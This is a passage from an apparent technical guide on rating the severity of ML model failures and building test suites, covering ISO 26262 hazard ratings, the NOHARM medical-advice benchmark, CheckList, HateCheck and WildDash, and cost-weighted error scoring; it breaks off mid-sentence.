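The methods can disagree completely. Take three failures in a fleet of cars that respond to signs while a driver supervises:

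- In low sun, the classifier misses a stop sign at a country crossroads, and another car hits the side of the vehicle.
- On a motorway, it mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign, the car brakes hard, and the driver behind runs into it.
- In town, it reads a speed limit as lower than it is, the car slows suddenly, and the car behind bumps it.

The numbers here are invented, with severity in arbitrary units of loss per crash.

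| Failure | Crashes per year | Loss per crash | Probability × severity | ISO ratings | ISO level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | 1 | 100 | 100 | S3, E2, C2 | A |
| False stop sign | 20 | 10 | 200 | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| False speed limit | 400 | 1 | 400 | S1, E4, C1 | QM |

The missed stop sign is the worst failure by severity alone, but it ranks last by probability times severity, where the bumps in town rank first. The false stop sign is worst by the ISO levels, because motorway driving is common and the driver behind can do little to avoid the crash.

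Part of the difference arises because exposure leaves out how often the classifier fails, which also affects the number of crashes per year. The team can therefore rate severity, exposure and controllability before testing the model, but it can't calculate crashes per year until afterward.

The ratings also change if nobody is supervising the car. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on controllability for cars that drive themselves, some of which may have no steering wheel, so a cautious analyst would give every failure C3. The missed stop sign and the false speed limit would then both rise to B, although the first could cause a death and the second a dented bumper.

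Low exposure and easy control can also give a deadly hazard a low rating. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) gives the example of adaptive cruise control on a tight exit ramp, where the radar may not let the system slow the car safely and the car may hit the one in front. The severity is S3, but the exposure is E2 and the controllability at most C1, so the level is QM. The final level may be higher, because the standard requires analysts to use the worst situation for each hazard. Van Eikema Hommes also sees no clear evidence that drivers would find this failure so easy to control.

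That study recommends rating by severity alone when there are no valid statistics, which amounts to setting the probability at 100%. The aviation software standard DO-178C already works this way, on the grounds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they can for random hardware faults. Some in the car industry object to the cost of this caution, while others reply that large production runs would spread that cost over many cars.

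Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether tables of frequency and severity improve decisions. Such tables can give very different risks the same rating, and they can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the table divides each into low and high at 0.5. A harm with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.4 is low on both. A harm with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.6 gets a higher rating because its severity is high, but its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the first harm. The problem is worst when the severe harms are the rare ones, as they often are in traffic.

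For abuse-case testing, severity alone is the better basis for deciding which failures to report separately. The team can then use exposure to divide its effort among them. It should record severity and exposure in separate columns, so that a low guess about exposure can't hide a deadly failure.

### Rating medical advice before testing the models

A team can set severity ratings before it sees any model's answers, as one medical benchmark did. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured the potential harm in language models' medical advice. Its cases came from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten fields. Physicians altered details such as exact ages and test results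 to protect the patients. The specialists also chose ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not affect the right advice. This gave 1,000 variants for checking whether a model's advice stays stable.

Next, eight language models listed good and bad actions that a model might recommend for each case, 17,278 in total. Physicians, with the help of two models, cut these to 4,249. For a simple urinary infection, the list might include ordering a urine test, which is appropriate, and prescribing opioids, which is not. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings.

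Their nine-point scale combines appropriateness and harm. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, 8 moderate harm and 7 mild harm. A rating of 1 means that taking the action could do severe harm, 2 moderate harm and 3 mild harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 could be taken or left out, and have no severity tier. The definitions of harm come from the World Health Organization, and the raters considered only medical harm to the patient.

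Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions. They count three ratings as concordant if the highest and lowest are no more than two points apart, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure shows that the physicians nearly always agreed on whether to take an action, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on severity. In 84% of cases, all three ratings matched or one differed by a single point, but even one point can change the tier. Wu and colleagues call severe ratings "inherently noisy" and count an action as severe only if all three physicians rated it so; otherwise, they move it down a tier.

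Because the ratings were fixed, the researchers could score any number of models without going back to the physicians. Another language model matched each answer to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases in which the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Several of the clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did better than the leading general models.

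Doing nothing would have carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems did. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A benchmark that counted only dangerous recommendations would miss these errors and give a perfect score to a model that said nothing. Omissions are also hard for doctors to notice, because an incomplete plan can look complete.

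The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. The automated scorer often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a model or a doctor may not see as part of the question. The list of actions also affects the share. In the 2025 version of the study, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but also 64% of those from a baseline that chose actions at random.

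That version also compared safety with other benchmarks for 31 models, a comparison the revision leaves out. Its safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Each benchmark accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety scores. The safety score did not correlate significantly with MedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

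The revised study includes a randomised trial with 101 physicians, who each worked on six cases. Access to an AI assistant improved their plans, but many hardly used it, and they often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. The researchers also had one model review another's advice, which sometimes reduced harm, but only when the final reviewer was a strong model.

These rates measure potential harm, based on a list of rated actions, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. The cases are difficult questions from outpatient care, mostly rated by specialists at academic hospitals. The scoring covers only recommendations that match the list, so it could miss a dangerous one that none of the eight models proposed.

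### Attacks and accidents

Software companies have long graded security flaws by severity. Microsoft calls its scale a "bug bar" and extended it to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates an altered input as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. Working out whether someone's record was in the training data is rated moderate if the data are confidential and low if they are public. The scale is a good model for abuse cases in that it rates consequences.

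However, the table covers only the consequences of attacks. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) explicitly limited an earlier supplement to intentional, malicious behaviour. The current page mentions harmful content that results from malfunctions, including content that encourages self-harm or treats some groups of people worse than others. But Microsoft only decides whether such reports are in scope for investigation and does not rate their severity. A team that borrowed the table would therefore have no tier for failures that happen without an attack, such as a model misreading a stop sign in low sun.

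Attacks also raise the question of probability again. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need models hardened against altered inputs, because attacks are unlikely and hardening costs accuracy. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the hardened model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, hardening breaks even when

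z = pA.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, hardening it is worthwhile only if that lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Training a hardened model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which makes hardening even less attractive.

The result depends heavily on severity. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

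z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

For k = 100, ignoring training costs, the company could give up almost 48 points of accuracy before hardening stopped being worthwhile. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

They sort attacks by how practical they are, using their own judgement of the probabilities. They rate tampering with training data as unrealistic or impractical for the average company. They consider altering inputs realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, but impractical when the attack requires complete knowledge of it. They recommend cheaper defences where possible, such as extra rules and random audits, but make an exception for products such as antivirus software, which attackers can buy and take apart. The same may be true of a car's sign classifier. Their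 argument is a good reason to estimate the probability of an attack before paying to prevent it, but it doesn't justify lowering the severity rating of a doctored stop sign, which is as dangerous to a cyclist as one hidden by glare.

### When raters disagree

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of models' answers on a five-point scale and reached an alpha of 0.80. *DisaBench* found only 0.43 to 0.56 for the severity of prompts about disability. Some of the gap may come from the material, since alpha tends to be higher when a set contains many obviously harmless and obviously dangerous items.

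*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that when raters disagreed, they usually differed by one step, most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". That is reassuring for a team that mainly cares about its top tier. But *PluriHarms* (2026), which had 100 people rate 150 prompts, found that opinions varied most for prompts of middling to high harm, where a team has to decide what counts as severe.

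Raters may also agree on the order of harms while using the scale differently. The median scores of *DisaBench*'s four raters ranged from 2 to 4, yet the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99). Worked examples for each tier could help bring their scores closer. Replacing people with language models would not easily solve this, since *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an alpha of about 0.04 among such models giving absolute scores.

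Raters will still disagree sometimes, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the results a great deal. Wu and colleagues require unanimity for the severe tier. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which also uses WHO harm levels, instead takes the more severe rating when two clinicians differ. Suppose three raters each have an 80% chance of calling a certain failure severe, independently of one another. The failure would count as severe 51% of the time under a unanimity rule and 99% of the time under a rule that takes the most severe rating.

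The choice to leave out disputed cases can also change the harm rate. In *DisaBench*, two raters disagreed about whether 143 of 525 answers were harmful. The harm rate was 17.5% among the answers they agreed on, and 23.6% for the whole set after another rater settled the disputes.

When raters disagree, a team choosing which failures to test should use the more severe rating, because overrating a failure only leads to some extra testing. For a published severe-error rate, the team can reasonably count only the errors that every rater called severe, so that one unusually strict rater doesn't inflate the rate. The team should report which rule it used and keep the individual ratings so that others can apply a different one.

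### One scale or several

Raters who agree on how severe each injury is may still have no way to compare an injury with an insult. Raff and colleagues recall that in 2015 Google's image classifier labelled two Black people as "gorillas". Under ISO 26262 this would be rated S0, because the standard's severity classes cover only physical injury. Wu and colleagues avoided a similar difficulty by telling their raters to ignore financial harm. Each scale is easy to use because it leaves out other kinds of harm, but a team that adopts one may treat those harms as if they didn't matter.

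The case for a single scale is that developers have to make trade-offs anyway, because their time is limited and fixing one failure first delays fixing another. They weigh harms such as insults and injuries against each other when they choose what to fix first, and nobody can check how unless they state the weights they use. A single scale also lets developers compare models directly. For the sign classifier, where nearly all the harm comes from crashes, one scale is enough to fill in a severity matrix.

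The argument against combining different harms into one score is that the weights may have no good basis. Even within medicine, Wu and colleagues needed weights for their overall score and gave mild, moderate and severe harm 1, 8 and 24 points. They chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable, which is sensible but doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. By those weights, avoiding 25 mild harms makes up for causing one severe harm, a trade many patients would refuse. Weights are even harder to justify when the harms fall on different people, because insulting fewer users doesn't help the blind man who ate an allergen after a photo app misread a label.

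When a model can do several kinds of harm, rating each kind on its own scale is the safer default. Raters can put a racist label in the top tier for insults without comparing it with a broken leg. If the team later has to choose between two models, it can work out how many insults would have to be as bad as one injury to change the decision. Suppose that on the same tests one model makes 2 errors that could injure someone and 40 that insult someone, while another makes 3 and 10. The first is better only if one possible injury is worse than 30 insults. People may still disagree about that, but they can debate it without agreeing on an exact weight for either harm.

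## Turning a situation into test cases

An abuse case describes who gets hurt and how, but it can't be run on a model as written. A test needs an input, an expected output, and a rule for deciding whether the model's actual output passes. One situation usually turns into dozens or hundreds of tests.

In one case written for a social network's hate speech filter, a woman receives a hateful message from a stranger and posts its words to ask how she can report him. The filter removes her post because of the words she quoted. She gets no advice, the network may suspend her account, and the man keeps sending messages.

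### Expected outputs and pass rules

The team can start by writing the woman's post, but a filter that never removed anything would pass that test. So the team also adds posts that resemble hers but should be removed.

| Input | Expected output | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| A man just sent me "women are disgusting". How do I report him? | Not hateful | The post stays up |
| The same post with "my neighbour" in place of "a man" | Same as for the original post | The decision doesn't change |
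| Women are disgusting. | Hateful | The filter removes the post |
| My brother says "women are disgusting", and he's right. | Hateful | The filter removes the post |

The pass rule has to match how the product works. Many filters output a score, and the social network chooses the cutoff above which it removes a post. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective, a commercial filter from Google, with a cutoff of 50%. If a network removes posts only above 80%, testing at 50% would count failures that no user sees. If the filter can also send posts to a moderator, the team must decide whether that counts as a pass. It might accept a review that leaves the post visible, but not one that hides it for two days.

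The expected output should come from a written policy. *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) gives the example "Artists are parasites". The post is insulting, but it is allowed under a policy that protects people's race or religion and not their profession, so nobody can determine the expected output from the post alone. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a comparison of moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences, some of which praised a group while calling it by a slur. Some systems treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence. Whether they were wrong depends on the network's rules, so the team should note which rule justifies each expected output. If no rule settles a case, the team should ask for a decision or leave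 the case out.

When an output has no single correct form, the team can list properties that every acceptable output must have. For example, if the network also has an assistant that answers the woman, each reply must link to the reporting form and must not suggest that she provoked the man. A program can check for the link. For vaguer properties, *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, from a course at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends using a language model as judge, after checking that its judgments match people's.

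### Where the inputs come from

Test inputs are usually easy to produce, but knowing the right output for each one is harder. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Test-writing methods differ in how they solve it and in how closely their inputs resemble real ones.

The easiest source of test cases is a slice of the data the company already has, meaning the part that fits some description. For the victim's report, the team could search old posts for quotation marks near the words "sent me", or take posts that moderators restored after an appeal. Such posts are real, and people may already have labelled them, so a slice suits situations that occur often. But a slice can be easier for a model than the situation it represents. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained to judge whether film reviews were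 positive. On review sentences containing a negation, the models were right 91.5% and 93.9% of the time. On purpose-written sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", they failed 74% and 30% of the time. The models probably did better on the film reviews because those contained other clues to the writer's opinion.

When real examples are scarce, the team can write templates. Filling in the pattern "[PERSON] just sent me '[GROUP] are disgusting'. [REQUEST]" with ten people, seven groups and five requests gives 350 posts that all have the same expected output. Templates also make it easy to compare groups, because two posts can differ in a single word.

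A team with many unlabelled posts can change each one and compare the model's outputs before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If f is the model, g a change to the input and h the change that should follow in the output, the test requires

f(g(x)) = h(f(x)).

If the woman adds the name of her town, h leaves the output unchanged. If she deletes everything except the quoted words, the output should flip from "not hateful" to "hateful". The first test doesn't require anyone to label x, but a filter that removes both versions of her post will pass it. Consistency tests therefore need to be combined with some tests that have a fixed expected output.

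When inputs are too detailed to write, the team can collect real ones or stage them, for example by hanging a half-slipped cover on a stop sign in a closed yard. For the filter, the team could ask a victim-support organisation for real reports, with the victims' consent and without their names. Collecting or staging inputs is probably the most expensive method per case, but real reports contain spelling mistakes, slang and anger that a tester might not think of.

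Simulation solves the oracle problem because the tester chooses the correct answer first and generates the input from it. A program puts a stop sign on a virtual street, draws the scene, adds fog, and checks whether the model's output matches the sign it placed. This suits scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. It works only where programmers can write down how the answer produces the input, which is why the CMU course gives cancer prognosis as a poor fit. For the victim's report, the nearest equivalent is to have a language model write posts of that kind, though real victims may not write like that.

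Finally, a team can search for inputs that make the model fail. An algorithm changes an input repeatedly and keeps the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. People can search too, as in Adversarial Nibbler, a Google competition for prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Searching suits tests for attacks, because attackers also search for such inputs, and it can reveal weaknesses nobody suspected. It doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

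### CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues combined several of these constructions in CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Testers fill in a table with a row for each ability a model needs, such as handling negation or typing errors, and a column for each of three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. The model fails if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.
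- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet seem more positive, so the model fails if its score rises by more than 0.1.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's service failed the "You are lame" type of test 34.6% of the time, and swapping one place name for another changed 20.8% of its predictions. Adding a random link or username changed 24.8% of Amazon's predictions. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed 100% of the time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time. They chose to print tests with high failure rates, so these figures show particular weaknesses, not typical performance.

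Microsoft's team then spent about five hours with CheckList. It thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many new bugs in a product it had already tested extensively. In a separate experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those who received a list of abilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs, and those who also had templates wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from the list, and with six people in each group, the small extra gain from templates could easily be chance.

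### HateCheck and classifiers with equal scores

HateCheck applies the same idea to hate speech. Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets themselves. From this work, the researchers listed 59 model abilities that they might test. They dropped those that needed context beyond a single English text and those, such as handling humour, that had no agreed answer. Each of the remaining 29 became a functional test, a set of cases that all have the same expected output. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and 11 contain harmless posts that resemble them.

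The researchers wrote 3,901 cases, 3,495 of them from templates covering seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled each case. Fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label on 22 cases, so the researchers removed these and every other case from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

Several interviewees had complained that filters remove posts criticising hate, and one functional test consists of 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it. These posts resemble the victim's report. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two BERT models, trained on different collections of tweets, and from two commercial filters.

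| Test cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Negates hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| All non-hateful cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Whole suite | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective has the best overall score but would remove most of the posts that condemn hate. SiftNinja leaves most of them up only because it flags hardly anything, and it would look like the safest filter if the test had no hateful cases.

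The two BERT models had almost the same F1 score on held-out tweets, 70.8 and 70.3, averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes. But on template posts about disabled people, one was right 71% of the time and the other 37%. Different training data could explain that gap, but Calabrese and colleagues found similar gaps after training RoBERTa five times on the same posts and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Two of the classifiers had identical F1 scores of 79.04, but on HateCheck's test of attacks on individuals, one scored 72.31% and the other 50.77%.

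The posts in that test, such as "You make me sick", insult an individual rather than a protected group, so they aren't hateful under HateCheck's definition. The test has only 65 posts, so the gap of more than 21 points amounts to 14 posts. Another pair of classifiers both had an F1 of 80.74, which would have given a developer comparing F1 scores no reason to prefer either. On positive statements about groups, such as "I love immigrants", one got 62.86% right and the other 23.33%.

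*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the suite to ten languages, with 27 functional tests in most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so a team can't simply translate its templates from one language to another.

### What newer models score

Posts that quote hate remained difficult to classify for years. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that the open language models Llama-3, Flan-T5 and Mistral misjudged on average 94%, 85% and 77% of them, respectively.

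The best current models come close to solving the suite as a whole. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports the same averaged F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, as 0.976 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for its GPT-5.6 Luna. A model that scores 0.976 could still wrongly flag about 75 harmless posts. If all of these were among the 173 posts that quote hate to condemn it, the model would fail on 43% of them. That is an extreme case, but a team worried about victims' reports needs the result for that test, not the total.

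Success on HateCheck also doesn't carry over to ordinary comments. On a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, Sol scored 0.682 and Luna 0.691. Decider scored 0.801, although it is a much smaller model and scored only 0.730 on HateCheck. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as hate, since each label is a majority vote among about three people. Some of the models may also have seen HateCheck in training, because its cases have been public for years.

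*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found a similar weakness on real tweets. GPT-5.1 could catch most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. The false alarms came mainly from offensive language that attacked no protected group. Röttger and colleagues had warned that a good result on their test suite shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and that the suite should complement held-out tests on real posts.

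### Hazards labelled image by image

Driving scenes are hard to write as templates, but a team can label real ones by the hazards they contain. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues did this in *WildDash* (2018) for models that assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or traffic sign. They merged the relevant entries of the CV-HAZOP checklist into ten hazard groups, because it is often impossible to tell from a blurred image whether motion or poor focus caused the blur. They then chose frames from dashcam videos on YouTube and labelled each hazard group in each frame as absent, low or high. The hidden test set has 141 ordinary images and 15 negative cases, which the system should decline to interpret.

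The score for one class is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to the class, that the model assigned to it, or both. The overall score averages this over classes. If N, L and H are the scores on images with none, a little and a lot of some hazard, the loss is

1 − min(L, H) / max(N, L).

The best baseline model scored 32.2 without overexposure, 23.5 with a little and 17.0 with a lot, a loss of 47%. The formula can also give a loss where there is none. The same model scored 31.0 without blur, 28.6 with a little and 32.8 with a lot, so it did best on the blurriest images, but the formula gives a loss of 8%.

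*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 paper by Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, describes WildDash 2, a much larger dataset with 5,032 scenes from videos recorded in more than 150 countries. Models now also have to separate individual objects, such as two cars side by side. The hidden set has 776 images, 144 of them negative cases. The researchers first trained one model on an existing street dataset. Training it further with WildDash 2 images raised its score from 37.6% to 42.2%. The table compares the losses under each hazard with those of the 2018 baseline and of the top entry in WildDash's public table as of April 2026.

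| Hazard | 2018 baseline | 2022, existing data | 2022, with WildDash 2 | Top public entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 8% | 23% | 16% | 21% |
| Covered or altered road surface | 17% | 47% | 21% | 23% |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Objects partly hidden | 5% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30% | 15% | 22% |
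| Dirt or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% | 26% | 39% |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 9% | 12% | 6% | 13% |

The 2018 figures are based on few images, and they aren't directly comparable with the rest because the images and the score differ. Fog, rain and snow seemed almost harmless in 2018, partly because that category mixed light snowfall with heavy rain. The 2022 study added a statistical test for each loss but could not show a clear effect for lens distortion or for unusual vehicles and clothing, which appeared in few images. Extra training helped least with the windscreen, which suggests that a team should focus on that problem or clean the glass.

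WildDash's negative cases include an upside-down street, an aquarium, a close-up of a white wall and a road scene made of toys. Many benchmarks ignore areas without a valid label, so a model isn't penalised for labelling part of an aquarium as road. WildDash lets a model either mark an area as invalid or give a label that is clearly right, such as "sky" for the sky in an upside-down photograph. The organisers treat special processing of the negative images alone as cheating, because a car gets no warning that its camera has failed.

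The top entry in the public table scored 32.4% on ordinary images and 15.1% on negative ones. With only three entries, the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. It does show that a small loss can be misleading, because a model that scores low on ordinary images has less room to fall. The third-place entry loses only 9% under blur, compared with 21% for the leader, but it scored just 28.2% on ordinary images.

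### When the tests themselves are wrong

Synthetic inputs may be unlike anything the model will receive in use. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that hate-speech detectors did much worse on text written by people than on text generated by language models, so a test made only of generated posts could be far too easy. Constructed tests can also resemble one another more than they resemble real posts. Paschalides and colleagues trained a small classifier on texts that people had written to fool other classifiers, and it scored 0.845 on HateCheck, a constructed test, compared with 0.273 when trained on real comments.

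The remedy is to also test on some real cases of the same situation, even if there are only 20 or 30. If the filter fails often on real reports and rarely on the templates, the team should rewrite the templates. People can also flag cases that look unnatural, as HateCheck's annotators did. For images, Zendel and colleagues decided against adding artificial lens distortion, although they had hardly any real examples. This leaves a gap in the test set, but a gap is easier to notice than unrealistic cases.

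Wrong labels are common enough to appear in published suites. Kim (2025) corrected errors in HateCheck while adding a third class. CheckList's published examples give "negative" as the expected output for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", though this may be a misprint. Labels are especially likely to be wrong when a test changes an existing input, because the change can alter the right answer. Calabrese and colleagues describe an automated test that adds words typical of hateful posts to harmless ones and still labels the results harmless. Adding "#kill" to a post that names a religious group turns it into a threat, and the test then marks a model wrong for classifying it as hateful.

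Several people should therefore label each case without seeing the intended answer, and relabel any input that is later changed. The team should also recheck some of the tests that the model passed, because if it looks for wrong labels only among the failures, every correction raises the score.

A model can also learn the templates. If developers add failed cases to the training data, the filter may learn that "just sent me" means "leave this post up", and an abuser could use the same words. Splitting the cases at random between training and testing doesn't help, because posts from one template would end up in both sets. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 papers on testing methods. Nine retrained a model on the inputs they had generated, and seven of those nine then evaluated it using the same source inputs.

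To prevent this, the team should keep every case made from a test template out of training, along with every edited version of a text used in testing. Paschalides and colleagues applied this kind of rule to a dataset in which annotators had made small changes to existing posts, and had to remove 14.7% of the training texts. A public test suite also needs a private set of cases with new wording, since any later model may have trained on the published ones.

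Choosing cases because one model fails them distorts its comparison with other models. Suppose filters A and B each wrongly remove 10% of victims' reports, independently. If the team collects only reports that A removes, A will fail every test and B about a tenth of them, although the filters are equally good. The number of failures is also easy to inflate because, as Ghamizi and colleagues point out, a tester who has found one failing input can produce many more by making tiny changes to it.

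The team should count such near-copies as a single failure and record which model it used in the search. It can then identify what the failing inputs have in common, perhaps that the victim quoted the abuse in capital letters, and record it as a new situation. The team can compare A and B fairly on new cases of that situation, chosen before anyone runs a model on them.

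## Scoring harmful failures apart from the ordinary error rate

After testing, the team has a list of failures, each with a severity tier. People who compare models or decide on a release want a few numbers instead of the whole list. The team can calculate these numbers in several ways, and different methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Counts, sums and limits

The simplest score is the error rate for each tier, nₖ / N, where nₖ is the number of errors in tier k and N is the number of tests. The rate for the highest tier is the severe-error rate. These rates need no weights, so nobody has to decide how many minor errors equal a severe one. But if one model makes fewer severe errors and another makes fewer moderate ones, the rates alone aren't enough to decide which model is better.

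A cost-weighted sum does settle it. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of signs of class i that the model labels as class j, and let cᵢⱼ be the cost of that mistake, taken from the severity matrix. The average cost per test is

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ / N.

One way to score failures is to multiply the probability of each by its severity and add the results. Correct outputs have a severity of 0, so if every mistake has a severity of 1, the sum is the ordinary error rate. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) weights failures by severity in this way. For example, reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is dangerous, but mistaking a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign matters less, because both tell the driver to take care.

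The frequencies in this sum come from the test set. If stop signs make up a tenth of the photographs but only a hundredth of the signs on the road, the sum gives missed stop signs ten times their real share. The team can correct this by using exposure:

Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where πᵢ is the share of signs on the road that belong to class i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of those that the model labels j.

A severity matrix gives every missed stop sign the same cost, wherever the sign stands. Weighted precision and recall can take the place into account. Recall is the share of real stop signs that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "stop" outputs that are right. If each case has a weight w for the harm that an error would do there, then

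weighted recall = (sum of w over the stop signs found) / (sum of w over all stop signs),

weighted precision = (sum of w over the correct "stop" outputs) / (sum of w over all "stop" outputs).

Suppose a test has 100 stop signs. Ten stand outside schools and have a weight of 10, and the other 90 have a weight of 1. A model that misses five of the school signs has an ordinary recall of 95% but a weighted recall of 140/190, or 74%. If it misses five of the other signs instead, its weighted recall is 97%. Precision needs its own weights because a false "stop" causes sudden braking, which is worse on a motorway than in a car park.

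Language models raise another problem, since they may answer the same question differently each time. The team can ask k times and score only the worst answer. If each answer independently has a probability p of being severely wrong, the worst of k answers is severely wrong with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 9.6% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred, so this figure is hard to interpret unless the team also reports the number of answers sampled. Scoring the worst answer makes sense when testing for attackers, who can keep trying, but the average is more informative for ordinary users who ask once.

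Finally, the team can set a hard limit on one kind of failure. For example, it might reject any classifier that misses more than two of 1,000 stop signs, however well it does on everything else. Among the classifiers that pass, the team chooses the one with the lowest average cost. It still needs the number of missed stop signs, because both three and thirty would exceed the limit.

### A better score with more severe errors

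As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team updates its sign classifier and tests both versions on the same 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show stop signs. All the severe errors are missed stop signs. The team gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 5 and 25. Each version's safety score is 100 minus its total error weight per 1,000 photographs.

| | Weight | Old version | New version |
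|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Moderate errors | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Mild errors | 1 | 200 | 80 |
| All errors | | 250 | 116 |
| Total cost | | 650 | 580 |
| Safety score | | 35 | 42 |

The safety score rises from 35 to 42 and accuracy rises from 97.5% to 98.8%, but the new version misses six more stop signs, a 60% increase. The safety score still rises because, with these weights, the improvement on milder errors outweighs the additional misses.

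The team can check how much the result depends on the weights. If a severe error has weight w and the other weights stay the same, the old version has a weighted error total of 400 + 10w and the new one has 180 + 16w. The totals are equal when w is about 37, so anyone who thinks missing a stop sign is more than 37 times as bad as a mild error should prefer the old version.

### Do severe errors follow the ordinary error rate?

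The severe-error rate is a product of two numbers:

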